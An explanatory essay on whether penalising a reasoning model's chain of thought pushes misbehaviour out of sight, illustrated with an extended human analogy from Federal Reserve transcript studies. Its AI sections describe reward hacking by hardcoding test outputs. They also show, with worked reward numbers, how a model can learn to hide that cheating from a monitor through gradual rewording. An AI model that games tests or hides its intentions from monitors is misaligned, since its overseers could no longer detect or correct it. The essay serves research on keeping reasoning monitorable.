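# Does scoring a model's private reasoning push its real deliberation out of sight?

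## What a chain of thought is and what it means to score it

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called a chain of thought (CoT), before it answers. Most of this text is ordinary prose and calculation in which the model restates the problem, tries different approaches, checks results and abandons approaches that fail. AI developers read chains of thought, or have other models read them, to catch cheating and deception. Some developers have also rewarded or penalised the text itself during training. This might improve the model's behaviour, or it might produce reasoning that scores better without changing the behaviour.

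### How a model comes to write one

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It uses all the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next token. The software draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The model writes its chain of thought the same way it writes its answer, but the chain of thought comes first, so everything in it can influence the answer.

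*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained such a model. DeepSeek gave an existing language model a template with one pair of tags for the reasoning and another for the answer. It then applied reinforcement learning, which needs a score rather than worked examples. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question. A program scored each attempt, mainly by checking the final answer against a key or running the code against test cases, and the training algorithm compared that score with the average for the 16. It made attempts above the average more probable in future and attempts below it less probable. Each update covers the reasoning and the answer together, so it reinforces a mistaken step in a successful attempt along with the step that corrected it.

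During training, this first model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Its chains of thought grew much longer, with more rechecking and more alternative approaches, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became more common. DeepSeek had not taught the model any of this directly. The company had skipped human-written examples at this stage because it hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning might limit the model's exploration.

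### Who can read it

Users of these models seldom see the raw text. OpenAI charges customers for reasoning tokens but does not show them, and a request can use anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands. Customers can ask for a summary instead, according to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for programmers. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the equivalent guide to the Claude models, describes a similar arrangement. No setting returns the raw chain of thought, a separate model writes the summary, and on recent models customers get the summary only if they request it.

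Anthropic at first showed users Claude's raw thought process and gave their trust as one of its reasons. OpenAI hid the raw text from the start, with its o1 models in 2024. The programmer Simon Willison objected at the time. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, he took one of OpenAI's stated reasons, competitive advantage, to mean that it did not want rivals training on the text.

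The public can't see this reasoning, but the developer, which sets the rewards, can read all of it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra lists monitoring of full chains of thought among the company's internal safeguards. One safety argument for keeping the reasoning from the public is that outside readers would create pressure to "sanitize" it. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, declines to recommend publication for this reason.

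No one, including the developer, can read the model's whole computation in its chain of thought, because the model does a great deal of arithmetic between tokens that never appears as words.

### Four ways to score the same attempt

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) uses a coding task that makes the kinds of reward easy to compare. The model receives a programming problem and two tests that its code should pass, while the experimenters hold back a third. Suppose the problem is to write a function that returns the largest number in a list. The visible tests are the list 3, 9, 4, which should give 9, and the list 7, 2, which should give 7. The hidden test is the list −5, −1, which should give −1. An honest solution goes through the list and keeps track of the largest number so far, while a cheating solution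 returns 9 for the first list and 7 for any other.

An **outcome reward** depends only on the final answer or action. Here it is 1 if the code passes both visible tests and 0 otherwise, so the honest function and the cheating one both earn 1. Earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend is called reward hacking. The hidden test does not affect the reward; the experimenters use it afterwards to find out which function the model wrote. Outcome rewards are easy to compute when a program can check the answer, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, but they are sparse, giving one number for a whole attempt and no indication of which step made the difference.

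An outcome reward also puts no direct pressure on the wording of the reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from AI companies, government institutes and universities, gives this as the main reason to read the reasoning. Training penalises a model for showing in its answers that it intends to misbehave. If nothing penalises the model for showing this in its chain of thought, the intent may still appear there.

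A **process reward** depends on the reasoning text, and it can serve quite different ends.

A reward for *correct steps* grades each line of the reasoning and adds up the marks. In the example, "take the first number and replace it whenever a larger one turns up" would earn a mark. "Start from zero" would lose one, because that method fails on a list of negative numbers. The aim is usually better problem-solving, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* cites work by Lightman and colleagues in which grading each step improved mathematical reasoning. But the grader is normally a trained model, and *VeriGate* (2026), a proposal for combining both kinds of reward, warns that such graders can be biased and open to reward hacking. For that reason, DeepSeek did not use learned graders on its reasoning tasks.

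A reward for *length or style* might deduct a fraction of a point for every hundred words of reasoning about the list function, or require English throughout. DeepSeek's R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single chain of thought, so when the company trained its successor, R1, it added a style reward equal to the proportion of words in the target language. The text became easier to read, but performance fell slightly.

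A reward for *acceptable content* deducts points when the reasoning contains something the developer does not want, such as "I'll just return the two expected values" on the coding task. DeepSeek's harmlessness reward for R1 covered both the reasoning and the answer, but its helpfulness reward covered only the final summary because the company wanted to interfere with the reasoning as little as possible.

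Content rewards carry the most obvious risk. The model can avoid the deduction either by writing the honest function or by writing the cheating function and leaving out the sentence that admits it. A length penalty can have a similar effect by accident, because it penalizes every sentence and the model can often drop an admission of cheating without getting the answer wrong. Korbak and colleagues nonetheless do not rule out process rewards, which could make models reason in safer ways and help with tasks whose final answers are hard to check.

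### Why the text can be informative

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect a chain of thought to reveal what a model is doing. The first is necessity, because some tasks are too hard for the model to complete without writing out its reasoning. The second is propensity, the model's tendency to write its reasoning down even when the task does not require it.

The case for necessity rests on the Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models. A Transformer passes each token through a fixed stack of layers, and information moves only upwards. A result computed near the top cannot return to the bottom for further processing unless the model writes it out as a token and reads it back in. A long enough series of dependent steps must therefore pass through the text, which acts as working memory. People can usually follow that text because the model learned to write from human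 language. But training could in principle give words meanings that no human reader knows, and even on a hard task the text might include the harmless part of the reasoning but not the incriminating part.

Propensity is weaker protection, but it accounts for some striking cases of models being caught. Models that exploit flaws in their tests have written "Let's hack" in their chains of thought. Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how much of monitoring's success so far comes from necessity and how much from propensity. In the list function example, returning two fixed numbers takes almost no reasoning, so a model that mentions the plan does so out of habit, which training can change. A long plan to sabotage a project without detection probably needs written steps.

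The range of tasks that require written reasoning is also shrinking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how hard a mathematics problem models could solve with no written working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier model. Researchers call this ability no-CoT capability, and it reduces the necessity of written reasoning. The corresponding measure for propensity is CoT controllability, which is how well a model can shape its reasoning text on instruction while still solving the task. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI tracked both in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), as imperfect proxies for how readable models will remain. They expect more intelligent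 models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

### Monitorability and its measure

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Research on chains of thought uses the term more narrowly, to mean how well a monitor can tell what the model is doing from its reasoning text. The monitor is a person or, far more often, another language model. In Anwar and colleagues' definition, the monitor receives the prompt and the chain of thought, but not the answer, and has to judge whether the answer will have some property, such as containing code written only to pass the visible tests.

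The most common score is g-mean², which Yong, Arnav and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training*, adopt from earlier work by Guan and colleagues. It multiplies two rates:

$$g\text{-mean}^2 = \text{true positive rate} \times \text{true negative rate}$$

The true positive rate is the share of real cases that the monitor catches. The true negative rate is the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 90% of real cases and clears 95% of innocent ones scores 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855. Because the rates are multiplied, a monitor can't score well by flagging everything or by flagging nothing. In both cases one of the rates is 0, so the score is 0.

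A score of 0.855 can still come with many false alarms. If 20 runs in 1,000 involve misconduct, this monitor catches 18 of them but also flags 49 of the 980 innocent runs. Only about a quarter of its flags are correct. The score measures how well the text separates guilty runs from innocent ones and does not reflect how common misconduct is.

In some experiments, researchers cannot label individual runs. They may put a hint at an answer in the prompt and check whether the chain of thought shows its influence, but a model that gives the hinted answer might have given it anyway. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes the usual remedy of comparing runs with and without the hint. If the hinted answer appears in 60% of runs with the hint and 20% without it, the hint accounts for at least 40 of those 60 percentage points. The monitor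 then needs to flag only two-thirds of the hinted answers to get full credit for catching real cases.

A score of this kind can show the protection that comes from a model needing to write out its reasoning. Yong and colleagues trained a small open model on mathematical reasoning that they had rewritten in the voices of different characters, then gave it hidden side tasks. The trained model's g-mean² averaged 0.07 below the original model's on side tasks that needed written reasoning, and 0.16 below on those that didn't.

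Errors by the monitor can also cause a low score. Anwar and colleagues distinguish a monitor's failure to interpret the reasoning from its failure to recognise misconduct even with correct information about what the model will do. Comparisons of scores before and after training are therefore most informative when they use the same monitor.

### The question in testable form

Suppose a model writes cheating code in 200 of 1,000 runs, and a monitor catches 180 of them by reading the reasoning. The developer then trains the model further with a penalty for reasoning that reveals cheating. In another 1,000 runs, the monitor flags 18, with no false alarms. The model may now cheat in only 20 runs, with the monitor still catching 90% of them. Or it may still cheat in 200 runs but reveal it in the reasoning in only 18. The developer can't tell from the number of flags whether cheating fell by 90%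 or not at all.

The hidden test can show whether cheating has fallen or only its mention has, because it checks the code, not the reasoning. If the monitor clears innocent runs at the same 95% rate, g-mean² stays at 0.855 when cheating has fallen and drops to about 0.086 when only its mention has. An experiment on scored reasoning therefore has to report how often the model misbehaves separately from how well the reasoning reveals it. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports both and also measures whether the reasoning shows that training rewarded the wrong thing, even in runs where the model does not cheat.

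A content penalty can hit reasoning that leads to no misconduct, so its effect on doubt and exploration needs a separate test. A model might write, "I could return the expected values, but the user wants a function that works on any list." A crude grader would deduct points even though the model considered the cheat and rejected it. Researchers can count rechecks, abandoned routes and expressions of uncertainty before and after training, and compare those counts with the model's success rate on problems too hard to solve without writing. If both the counts and the success rate fall, the penalty has probably damaged the model's deliberation. If only the counts fall, the model may have dropped steps it never needed, or it may now carry them out without writing them down.

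## What happens to human deliberation when it is recorded or judged

People also change how they argue when they expect someone to judge the record. The best-studied case is the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets interest rates for the US central bank, the Federal Reserve. In 1993 its members learned that the public would one day read their discussions almost word for word. Researchers have since compared their debates from before and after that.

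The Federal Open Market Committee has 19 seats. Seven belong to the governors of the Federal Reserve Board, including the chairman, and 12 to the presidents of the regional Reserve Banks. All the members speak at its eight meetings a year, but only 12 can vote at a time. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help write the minutes, and members believed that staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, the chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that typed transcripts still existed. The Fed agreed to publish them with a five-year delay and later extended the policy to future meetings.

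Greenspan had opposed this. He told Congress that members tried out many ideas they later rejected, and that they could not do so if they had to worry about "half-thought-through" notions becoming public. He predicted that the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Researchers can test this prediction because the old transcripts show what members said when they thought nobody else would read their words.

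### Disagreement with the chairman

Votes are a poor guide to what members think, because the committee has a strong custom of backing the chairman's proposal. The economist Ellen Meade therefore read the transcripts of 72 meetings from 1989 to 1997 and noted who disagreed aloud with the interest rate Chairman Greenspan proposed. She found disagreement in 11.8% of the opinions that voting members gave and 19.3% of those from members without a vote (Meade 2005).

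*Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) used data of this kind to test the theory that members who want outsiders to think them competent have more to lose from dissenting when outsiders will read what they said. Members became less willing to voice dissent once they expected the transcripts to be published, which supports the theory. The working-paper version (Meade and Stasavage, 2004) reports the same effect on opinions about the committee's "bias", its stated leaning on future rate changes. Their summary for the economics site VoxEU adds that interruptions and off-the-cuff remarks were frequent before 1993 and that prepared statements became more common afterwards.

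*Transparency and Pre-meetings* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2006) counts the cases in Meade's data for four years on either side of 1993. Among voting members, spoken disagreement fell from 48 of 325 opinions (15%) to 27 of 320 (8%). The table separates governors from presidents, and the presidents' figures are the totals minus the governors' cases.

| Voting members only | 1989–92 | 1994–97 | Change |
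|---|---|---|---|
| Governors: disagreed aloud | 17 | 5 | −71% |
| Presidents: disagreed aloud | 31 | 22 | −29% |
| Governors: voted against | 16 | 2 | −88% |
| Presidents: voted against | 19 | 11 | −42% |

These are small numbers, and publication was not the only change. The political scientists Gardner and Woolley point out that disagreement with Greenspan was already low, that new appointments brought more moderates onto the committee, and that Greenspan may have pressed harder for agreement. An easier economy is a less likely explanation. Swank and colleagues found that the committee changed its interest rate ten times in the later period and five in the earlier one, and that standard formulas for setting the rate fitted its decisions no better after 1993 than before.

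*Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) reports a similar result from a much larger dataset of 5,570 recommendations from 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008. Over the whole period, 22% of spoken recommendations differed from the final decision, compared with 7% of formal votes. After allowing for economic forecasts and members' backgrounds, the paper estimates that publication reduced disagreement with the chairman by about 10 percentage points among governors, from a starting rate of 29%, and by about 4 points among presidents. This comparison can't fully separate the effect of publication from other changes around 1993, but the gap between governors and presidents is harder to attribute to the economy, which was the same for both.

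### Preparation and conformity

Counting dissents can show only what publication suppressed. In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017) also looked for a benefit, which they call discipline. Members who expect outsiders to judge them have more reason to study the economy between meetings. The drawback is conformity, the tendency to stay close to the group to avoid being the only one who turns out to be wrong.

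They analysed two parts of each meeting separately. In the economic discussion, members take turns describing the state of the economy, using material they have gathered over several weeks. In the policy discussion, the chairman proposes an interest rate and the others respond, so they have a definite position to agree or disagree with. Discipline should therefore show up mainly in the first part and conformity in the second.

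Some of their measures are counts of words, statements, questions and numerals. To measure content, they used a topic model, an algorithm that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. It produced 40 topics, many easy to recognise, such as inflation or trade. They kept the topics that best predicted disagreement in Meade's data and used them to calculate how widely each member ranged across topics, how closely the member's mix of topics matched the committee's average, and how likely someone with that mix was to go along with Greenspan.

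In the policy discussion after 1993, the average member spoke 30% more words but made 16% fewer separate statements and asked 29% fewer questions. Numerals became 45% more common. On average, members' predicted probability of agreeing with Greenspan did not change.

Part of this could have other causes. After 1993 the Fed began to edit the transcripts lightly, which may have removed short interjections. Economists everywhere were also becoming more technical about interest rates. So Hansen and colleagues added a second comparison, between members with little experience in the Federal Reserve and members with a lot. Outsiders know less about the abilities of a newcomer, who therefore has more reason to worry about how the transcript will look. They estimated this equation:

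$$y_{it} = \alpha_i + \delta_t + \eta E_{it} + \varphi\,(T_t \times E_{it}) + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $y_{it}$ is one of the measures for member $i$ at meeting $t$, such as the count of numerals. $E_{it}$ is the member's years of experience in the Federal Reserve, and $T_t$ is 1 from November 1993 and 0 before. The term $\alpha_i$ controls for each member's usual style, and $\delta_t$ controls for anything that affected everyone at a given meeting, such as a recession. The coefficient $\varphi$ measures whether publication changed newer members more than experienced ones. For numerals in the economic discussion, it was −0.21 per year of experience. A newer member's count therefore rose by about 4 numerals per meeting relative to that of a colleague with 20 more years of experience, against a previous average of about 8.

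In the economic discussion, newer members used more data and raised topics their colleagues were not discussing. But in the policy discussion, they made 34% fewer statements and asked 52% fewer questions, relative to colleagues with 20 more years of experience. They also kept to a narrower range of topics, and their predicted chance of dissenting fell by about 3 percentage points. The sample included only the 19 people serving when the news broke, so new appointments can't explain the pattern.

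Hansen and colleagues tested these results by pretending that the change had come in October 1990 and rerunning the comparison. Almost nothing was statistically significant, as they had hoped. But the estimates at the false date included a 48% rise in newer members' use of numerals in the economic discussion, the same size as the real result, and falls in statements and questions about half as large as the real ones. With so few meetings, these estimates may be noise, or some of the gap between newer and older members may have opened before anyone knew about the transcripts. The change in agreement with Greenspan shows no sign of starting early, but it loses statistical significance when the topic model has 70 topics instead of 40, and the same comparison using Meade's hand-coded dissents gives no significant result.

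To find out which effect was larger, they measured each member's influence by comparing the topics that member raised in the economic discussion with the topics every member covered in the policy discussion later in the meeting. A member scores highly when colleagues, especially influential ones, go on to talk about the same topics. Because each score depends on the other members' scores, they calculated them with the method PageRank uses to rank web pages by their links. A second version of the measure compares the policy discussion at one meeting with the policy discussion at the next.

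By this measure, newer members gained influence after publication, even though they took less part in the exchange. Their influence relative to veterans rose by 2% to 7% within a meeting and by 1% to 6% from one meeting to the next, depending on how similarity was calculated. Their influence on Greenspan from one meeting to the next rose by 2% to 12%. Hansen and colleagues conclude that discipline was at least as strong as conformity, because other members would not take up a newcomer's topics unless the newcomer had something to tell them.

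Conformity could also produce this result. If newer members became better at guessing what Greenspan was about to raise, their topics would predict his without having influenced him. They brought less common topics into the economic discussion, which counts against this explanation for the influence within meetings. But conformity remains a possible explanation for the influence between meetings, which depends on the policy discussion, where their topics became narrower. Hansen and colleagues say their result does not show that US monetary policy improved.

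### Whether the reasoning got worse

Gardner and Woolley set out to measure reasoning rather than dissent. They compiled a dictionary of words and phrases that people use when they justify a claim or assess someone else's, and used a program to count the sentences containing them in every transcript from 1978 to 2007. These made up 14.3% of sentences before publication and 18.6% afterwards, but most of the rise came years before publication, at about the time Greenspan became chairman in August 1987. After they controlled for the chairman, the state of the economy and the amount of disagreement, publication had no significant effect. Contractions such as "I'm" became rarer at first, a sign of more formal speech, but that effect largely wore off.

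This is good evidence against Greenspan's prediction that the meetings would become almost useless. It is weaker evidence that nothing was lost. A statement written the day before can contain as many phrases of justification as a live argument, so counting them does not show whether anyone was still making up their mind. The studies conflict on back-and-forth exchange. Gardner and Woolley found that publication had no effect on how often the speaker changed, whereas Hansen and colleagues found fewer and longer turns. The studies cover different periods and use different controls, which may explain the conflict.

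A third group of researchers, Egesdal, Gill and Rotemberg, compared the Fed's discussions with its official meeting summaries, which had always been written for the public, and they describe the results in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Much Information Should Central Banks Share?* After the reform, the language of the two became much more similar, mostly because the discussions changed. A handful of words accounted for nearly all of the change. "Growth", "market" and "inflation" became more common in the meetings, and "think" became much less common. The decline of "think" fits Greenspan's worry about tentative ideas, since people often use the word to mark an opinion as their own and open to challenge. It could equally reflect a shift from talking to reading aloud.

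This evidence doesn't show whether the decisions were better or worse, which Iaryczower and colleagues tried to estimate with a mathematical model of the committee. In their model, some members are experts who know what the economy needs, while the rest have imperfect information, lean towards higher or lower rates, and want outsiders to take them for experts. Publication increased conformity among governors, but it also led members to suppress their own leanings to look competent and unbiased, and this second effect was larger. Members' recommendations became more accurate in recessions, less accurate in booms, and more accurate overall. The researchers had to infer both the right policy and the members' motives, so this finding is much less direct than a count of questions. Still, it gives a reason why people who hide part of what they think might sometimes decide better.

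### Whether the argument moved elsewhere

A smoother record could mean that members disagreed less or that they disagreed elsewhere. Calomiris and Mamaysky (2020) take the second view in *How Natural Language Processing Will Improve Central Bank Accountability and Policy*, writing that governors negotiate embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting. They cite the voting record from 1994 to 2013, when presidents cast 72 of the 76 dissenting votes.

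Their figures come from *Making sense of dissents* (Thornton and Wheelock, 2014), which records every FOMC dissent from 1936 to 2013. From 1957 to 2013, governors dissented 208 times and presidents 241 times. Subtracting the dissents after 1993 from these totals gives averages of about 5.5 a year for governors and 4.6 a year for presidents from 1957 to 1993. After 1993, governors dissented about once every five years and presidents about 3.6 times a year.

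Other counts support the governors' figure. Swank and colleagues, working from Meade's data, found two dissents by governors between 1994 and 1997. Lacker (2024), a former Reserve Bank president, used Thornton and Wheelock's record and reported two since 1995. These add up to four if both of the dissents that Swank and colleagues found came in 1994. Lacker also reported four since 1990, which conflicts with the count of 16 dissents by governors between 1989 and 1992 unless nearly all of those came in 1989.

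The timing of the fall in governors' dissents fits the publication of transcripts fairly well. Governors dissented about six times a year in the 1980s (63 times in all), four times a year in 1989–92, and once every two years in 1994–97. But other things affect dissent too. Thornton and Wheelock found that it rose sharply in the late 1970s and early 1980s, when inflation and unemployment were both unusually high. MUFG's *New Era of Fed FOMC Dissent Expected* (2026), a bank's note to its clients, predicts a lasting rise from the very low rates of the past 30 years, with the size of the rise depending on the next chairman and on political pressure. The transcripts will still come out after five years, so publication alone evidently doesn't determine how often members dissent.

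Voting records don't show where members argued, so the best evidence is the testimony of people who were there, which Swank and colleagues collected. Greenspan predicted in 1993 that publication would lead members to hold one-on-one discussions in advance and arrive at the meeting with their minds made up. Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, wrote in his memoir that Greenspan visited the governors before meetings to make sure he had their support. The discussion later moved to a Board meeting on the Monday before, which the presidents did not attend. Meyer called these sessions "a much truer give-and-take" than the formal meeting the next day, where members gave prepackaged presentations. Alan Blinder, another former governor, wrote that by the end of Greenspan's time members were reviewing drafts of the committee's public statement before the meeting.

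The private discussions took place, but there is no measure of how common they were before 1993. Meyer joined the Board three years after the change, so he could not compare the two periods from experience, and a chairman who wants votes has a reason to visit colleagues whether or not a transcript exists. The law also limits how much of the discussion could have moved into private. Since 1976 a federal act has required official bodies to do their business in announced meetings, and the FOMC broadly follows it, so the whole committee could not hold its debate privately the day before.

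The difference between governors and presidents fits the idea that discussion moved elsewhere. The governors work in the same buildings and could meet before the FOMC did, while the presidents work in 12 cities and kept dissenting. But Iaryczower and colleagues offer another explanation, that the typical governor cares more about reputation than the typical president. Private meetings with the chairman also can't explain everything that Hansen and colleagues found. Presidents who had no Monday meeting to attend were also arriving with scripts, and the differences between newer and older members became stronger when the analysis left out the governors.

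### When scrutiny helps

Andrea Prat, one of the three economists who did the text study, had earlier modelled when an employer benefits from watching an employee who cares about reputation. According to Swank and colleagues' summary of this 2005 model, the employer always gains from seeing the consequences of the employee's action but may lose from seeing the action itself. An employee who knows that the employer can see the action may ignore private information and do what an able person would be expected to do.

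An example with invented numbers shows how this happens. Suppose an adviser must recommend either keeping a policy or changing it, and keeping it is right 60% of the time. Half of all advisers are good and read the evidence correctly 90% of the time. The other half are poor and do no better than a coin toss. Advisers don't know which kind they are. If the evidence in front of an adviser points to a change, then a change is the right policy with a probability of

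$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.7}{0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.3} \approx 0.61,$$

where 0.7 is the average accuracy of the two kinds. The adviser ought to recommend it.

Suppose the employer sees only the recommendation. Good advisers who follow their evidence recommend keeping the policy 58% of the time and poor ones 50% of the time, because keeping it is usually right. Recommending a change therefore lowers the employer's estimate of the chance that the adviser is good from 50% to 46%, while recommending no change raises it to 54%. An adviser who cares enough about reputation will recommend keeping the policy even when the evidence favors a change. If the employer instead sees only the outcome, a success raises the estimate to 64% and a failure lowers it to 17%, so the adviser does best by following the evidence.

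Outsiders can also judge a committee member by whether colleagues agree. Swank and colleagues modelled three members, each of whom is either competent and always right or incompetent and guessing. If half of all members are competent, outsiders who see all three agree will put the chance that any one of them is competent at 64%. If one disagrees with the other two, that member's chance falls to 17%. In this model, open debate leads to the best decision, because once members have given their opinions in public they have no further reason to distort the vote. But members don't want to be seen to disagree, so they have a reason to settle matters privately beforehand. If some members are left out of those talks, the group can decide with less information than it would have had in a closed meeting.

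Psychologists have studied the same problem with individuals. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the experiments in their paper *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999). They found that having to justify a judgement sometimes improves thinking and sometimes only changes what people say. It helps most when people know, before they form an opinion, that they will have to justify it to a well-informed audience that wants accuracy and whose views they don't know. In an experiment by Tetlock, Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger, people gave their thoughts and positions on controversial political questions. Those who expected to explain themselves to a liberal or a conservative shifted their positions towards that person's. Those who did not know the listener's views wrote more complex thoughts and paid more attention to the other side. When people had already committed to a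 position, accountability made them defend it.

The review also distinguishes accountability for the process of deciding from accountability for the outcome. Process accountability tends to make people weigh evidence more evenly. In an experiment by Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates, it brought people's confidence closer to their actual accuracy, and outcome accountability did not. Prat's conclusion that an employer does better to look at results seems to contradict this because Prat and the review describe different audiences. Prat's adviser knows which recommendation will look clever. In the cases where the psychologists find that accountability helps, people don't know what the listener wants to hear, so the only way to prepare is to think the matter through.

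Observation can also stop people from trying things out. In *The Transparency Paradox* (2012), Ethan Bernstein studied this at a very large mobile-phone factory in China. Students from his team worked on the production lines without telling the other workers that they were researchers. They learned that workers had found faster ways to assemble the phones but went back to the official method whenever a manager came near, because it was less trouble than explaining. Bernstein then ran an experiment in which curtains hid some of the lines, and output on those lines rose by 10% to 15%. Managers could still count the phones and test their quality, so they could judge the results without seeing the method, which is the arrangement that Prat's theory favours. The curtains also gave each group some privacy from the rest of the factory, and fewer distractions may account for part of the gain.

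The Bank of England tries to get both benefits. Its rate-setting committee debates freely on the first day of its meeting, and on the second day members read out prepared explanations of their positions. Hansen and colleagues report that the Bank committed in 2015 to publishing transcripts of the second day after eight years and none of the first. The arrangement followed a review by Kevin Warsh, a former Fed governor. Hays reports in *Meade Wonders If Warsh's 2014 BOE Study Could Presage Changes* that Meade expects Warsh to seek more open debate at Fed meetings too.

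### What carries over to a trained model

Scoring a chain of thought is like publishing a transcript in that the judge sees the words but not the thinking behind them, so better words don't prove better thinking. Newer FOMC members quoted more figures after 1993, but they may have studied the economy harder or just brought more figures to read out. Hansen and colleagues needed a separate measure, influence, to argue that the members had studied harder. When a model's reasoning text improves under a process reward, finding out whether its thinking has improved also takes evidence from outside the text.

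The change comes about differently in a model. FOMC members adjusted as soon as they learned that outsiders would read the transcripts, years before anyone could read the new ones. Training makes low-scoring text less probable whether or not the model has any representation of a reader. The FOMC is therefore a poor guide to what happens when a developer reads chains of thought but never lets them affect the reward, because reading alone does not update a model.

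A model also has no equivalent of the governors' Monday meeting. Its reasoning can move only into the computation it performs between tokens or into other text, such as the answer. This makes moving the reasoning harder for a model than for a governor when a task needs written steps, but not when the plan is as short as returning two expected values.

Research on accountability finds that scrutiny improves thinking when people can't tell what the audience wants. A model scored by the same grader over many thousands of attempts is in nearly the opposite situation, because training moves it towards whatever that grader rewards. A content penalty in particular targets a fixed list of things. Of the conditions in Lerner and Tetlock's review, an audience whose views are unknown is probably the hardest to reproduce in training.

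Prat's result favours scoring outcomes, but it assumes that the judge sees the true consequences. A test suite often doesn't show them, as in the coding task, where cheating code passes both visible tests. The factory had a better measure, since a phone either works or doesn't. Developers who can measure the outcome only weakly have more reason to look at the process, which makes them more likely to run into the conformity problem.

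The FOMC studies are hard to interpret mainly because the change happened once, to one committee, while the economy and the membership were changing too. Experiments on models can avoid this difficulty, because a researcher can train two copies of a model, one with a penalty and one without, and give both the same problems. But the evidence about the Monday meetings came from Meyer, who attended them and later wrote about them. If a model's reasoning moves into its internal computation, researchers can't rely on the model's account of the move in the same way, because training has shaped that account too.

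## How a reward on reasoning text changes a model

When a developer scores the reasoning as well as the result, the total reward for one attempt in training is

$$R = R_{\text{task}}(o) + w\,S(z)$$

Here $o$ is the output, such as the code a model submits, and $z$ is the reasoning before it. $R_{\text{task}}$ is the outcome reward, $S$ is the score for the text, and $w$ is the weight the developer gives that score.

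Anwar and colleagues trained models with a reward of this form. A monitor read the reasoning, and the score was higher when the monitor concluded that the model was not cheating. For simplicity, let $S$ be −1 when the monitor flags the reasoning and 0 otherwise, so that $w$ is the size of the penalty.

### One training step

Training works as it did for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, but the algorithm now uses the difference between each attempt's total reward and the group's average:

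$$A_i = R_i - \bar{R}$$

A positive $A_i$ makes an attempt more probable, and a negative one makes it less probable. The usual version also divides by the spread of rewards in the group, which changes the size of the update but not its direction. Because $A_i$ applies to the whole attempt, a penalty for the reasoning also makes the code that followed it less probable, which is how penalising text can reduce cheating. Code that passes its tests also makes the reasoning before it more probable, whether or not that reasoning described the code accurately.

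Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a hard programming problem, with a penalty of 0.5. In ten attempts it doesn't cheat, and three of those pass the visible tests. In five attempts it says in its reasoning that it will cheat, and all five pass, but the monitor flags them. In the remaining attempt it cheats without mentioning it and passes, and the monitor doesn't flag it.

The three honest passes earn 1 each, the seven honest failures 0, the open cheats 0.5 each, and the silent cheat 1. The average is 0.41. Honest attempts earn 0.30 on average, so as a group they become less probable. Open cheats still earn 0.09 more than the average, though without the penalty they would have earned 0.44 more. The silent cheat earns 0.59 more. As silent cheating becomes more common, the average rises past 0.5, and open cheating then becomes less probable too.

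The update can act only on attempts the model wrote. If the model cheats silently once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 has a 1.6% chance of including one of these attempts, but 10,000 groups would include about 160. If it cheats silently once in 10 million attempts, those 10,000 groups would probably include none, and the penalty would favour whatever else the model had tried.

Anwar and colleagues therefore had to make sure their models would cheat. Before the coding experiment, they trained the model briefly on examples of code written to beat the tests, and in a mathematics experiment they gave the model instructions that hinted at the flaw. Their results show what a penalty does once a model has found an exploit, but not how often a model would find one unaided.

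A model can learn to conceal a cheat in small steps. In separate attempts, it might write "I'll hardcode the expected values", "I'll return what the tests need", and "I'll handle these two cases". If the monitor flags each version a little less often than the one before, training can move the model from the first to the last.

### When concealment pays

Over many updates, training tends to favour whichever sampled behaviour has the highest average reward. An example with invented numbers shows how a penalty affects that ranking.

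Honest work passes 30% of the time on a hard task and 95% of the time on an easy one, and the monitor never flags it. An exploit that the model mentions in its reasoning always passes, but the monitor flags it 90% of the time. If the model doesn't mention the exploit, the monitor flags it 5% of the time, but it passes 90% of the time because the model makes more mistakes when it writes less down.

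| Behaviour | Average reward with no penalty | Average reward with a penalty of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work, hard task | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Honest work, easy task | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Open exploit | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Unmentioned exploit | 0.90 | 0.875 |

Without a penalty, the open exploit earns the most reward on both tasks, and the monitor can detect it. With the same penalty and monitor on both tasks, honest work earns the most on the easy task, so the model stops cheating there. On the hard task, the unmentioned exploit earns the most, so the model keeps cheating but no longer mentions it in its reasoning.

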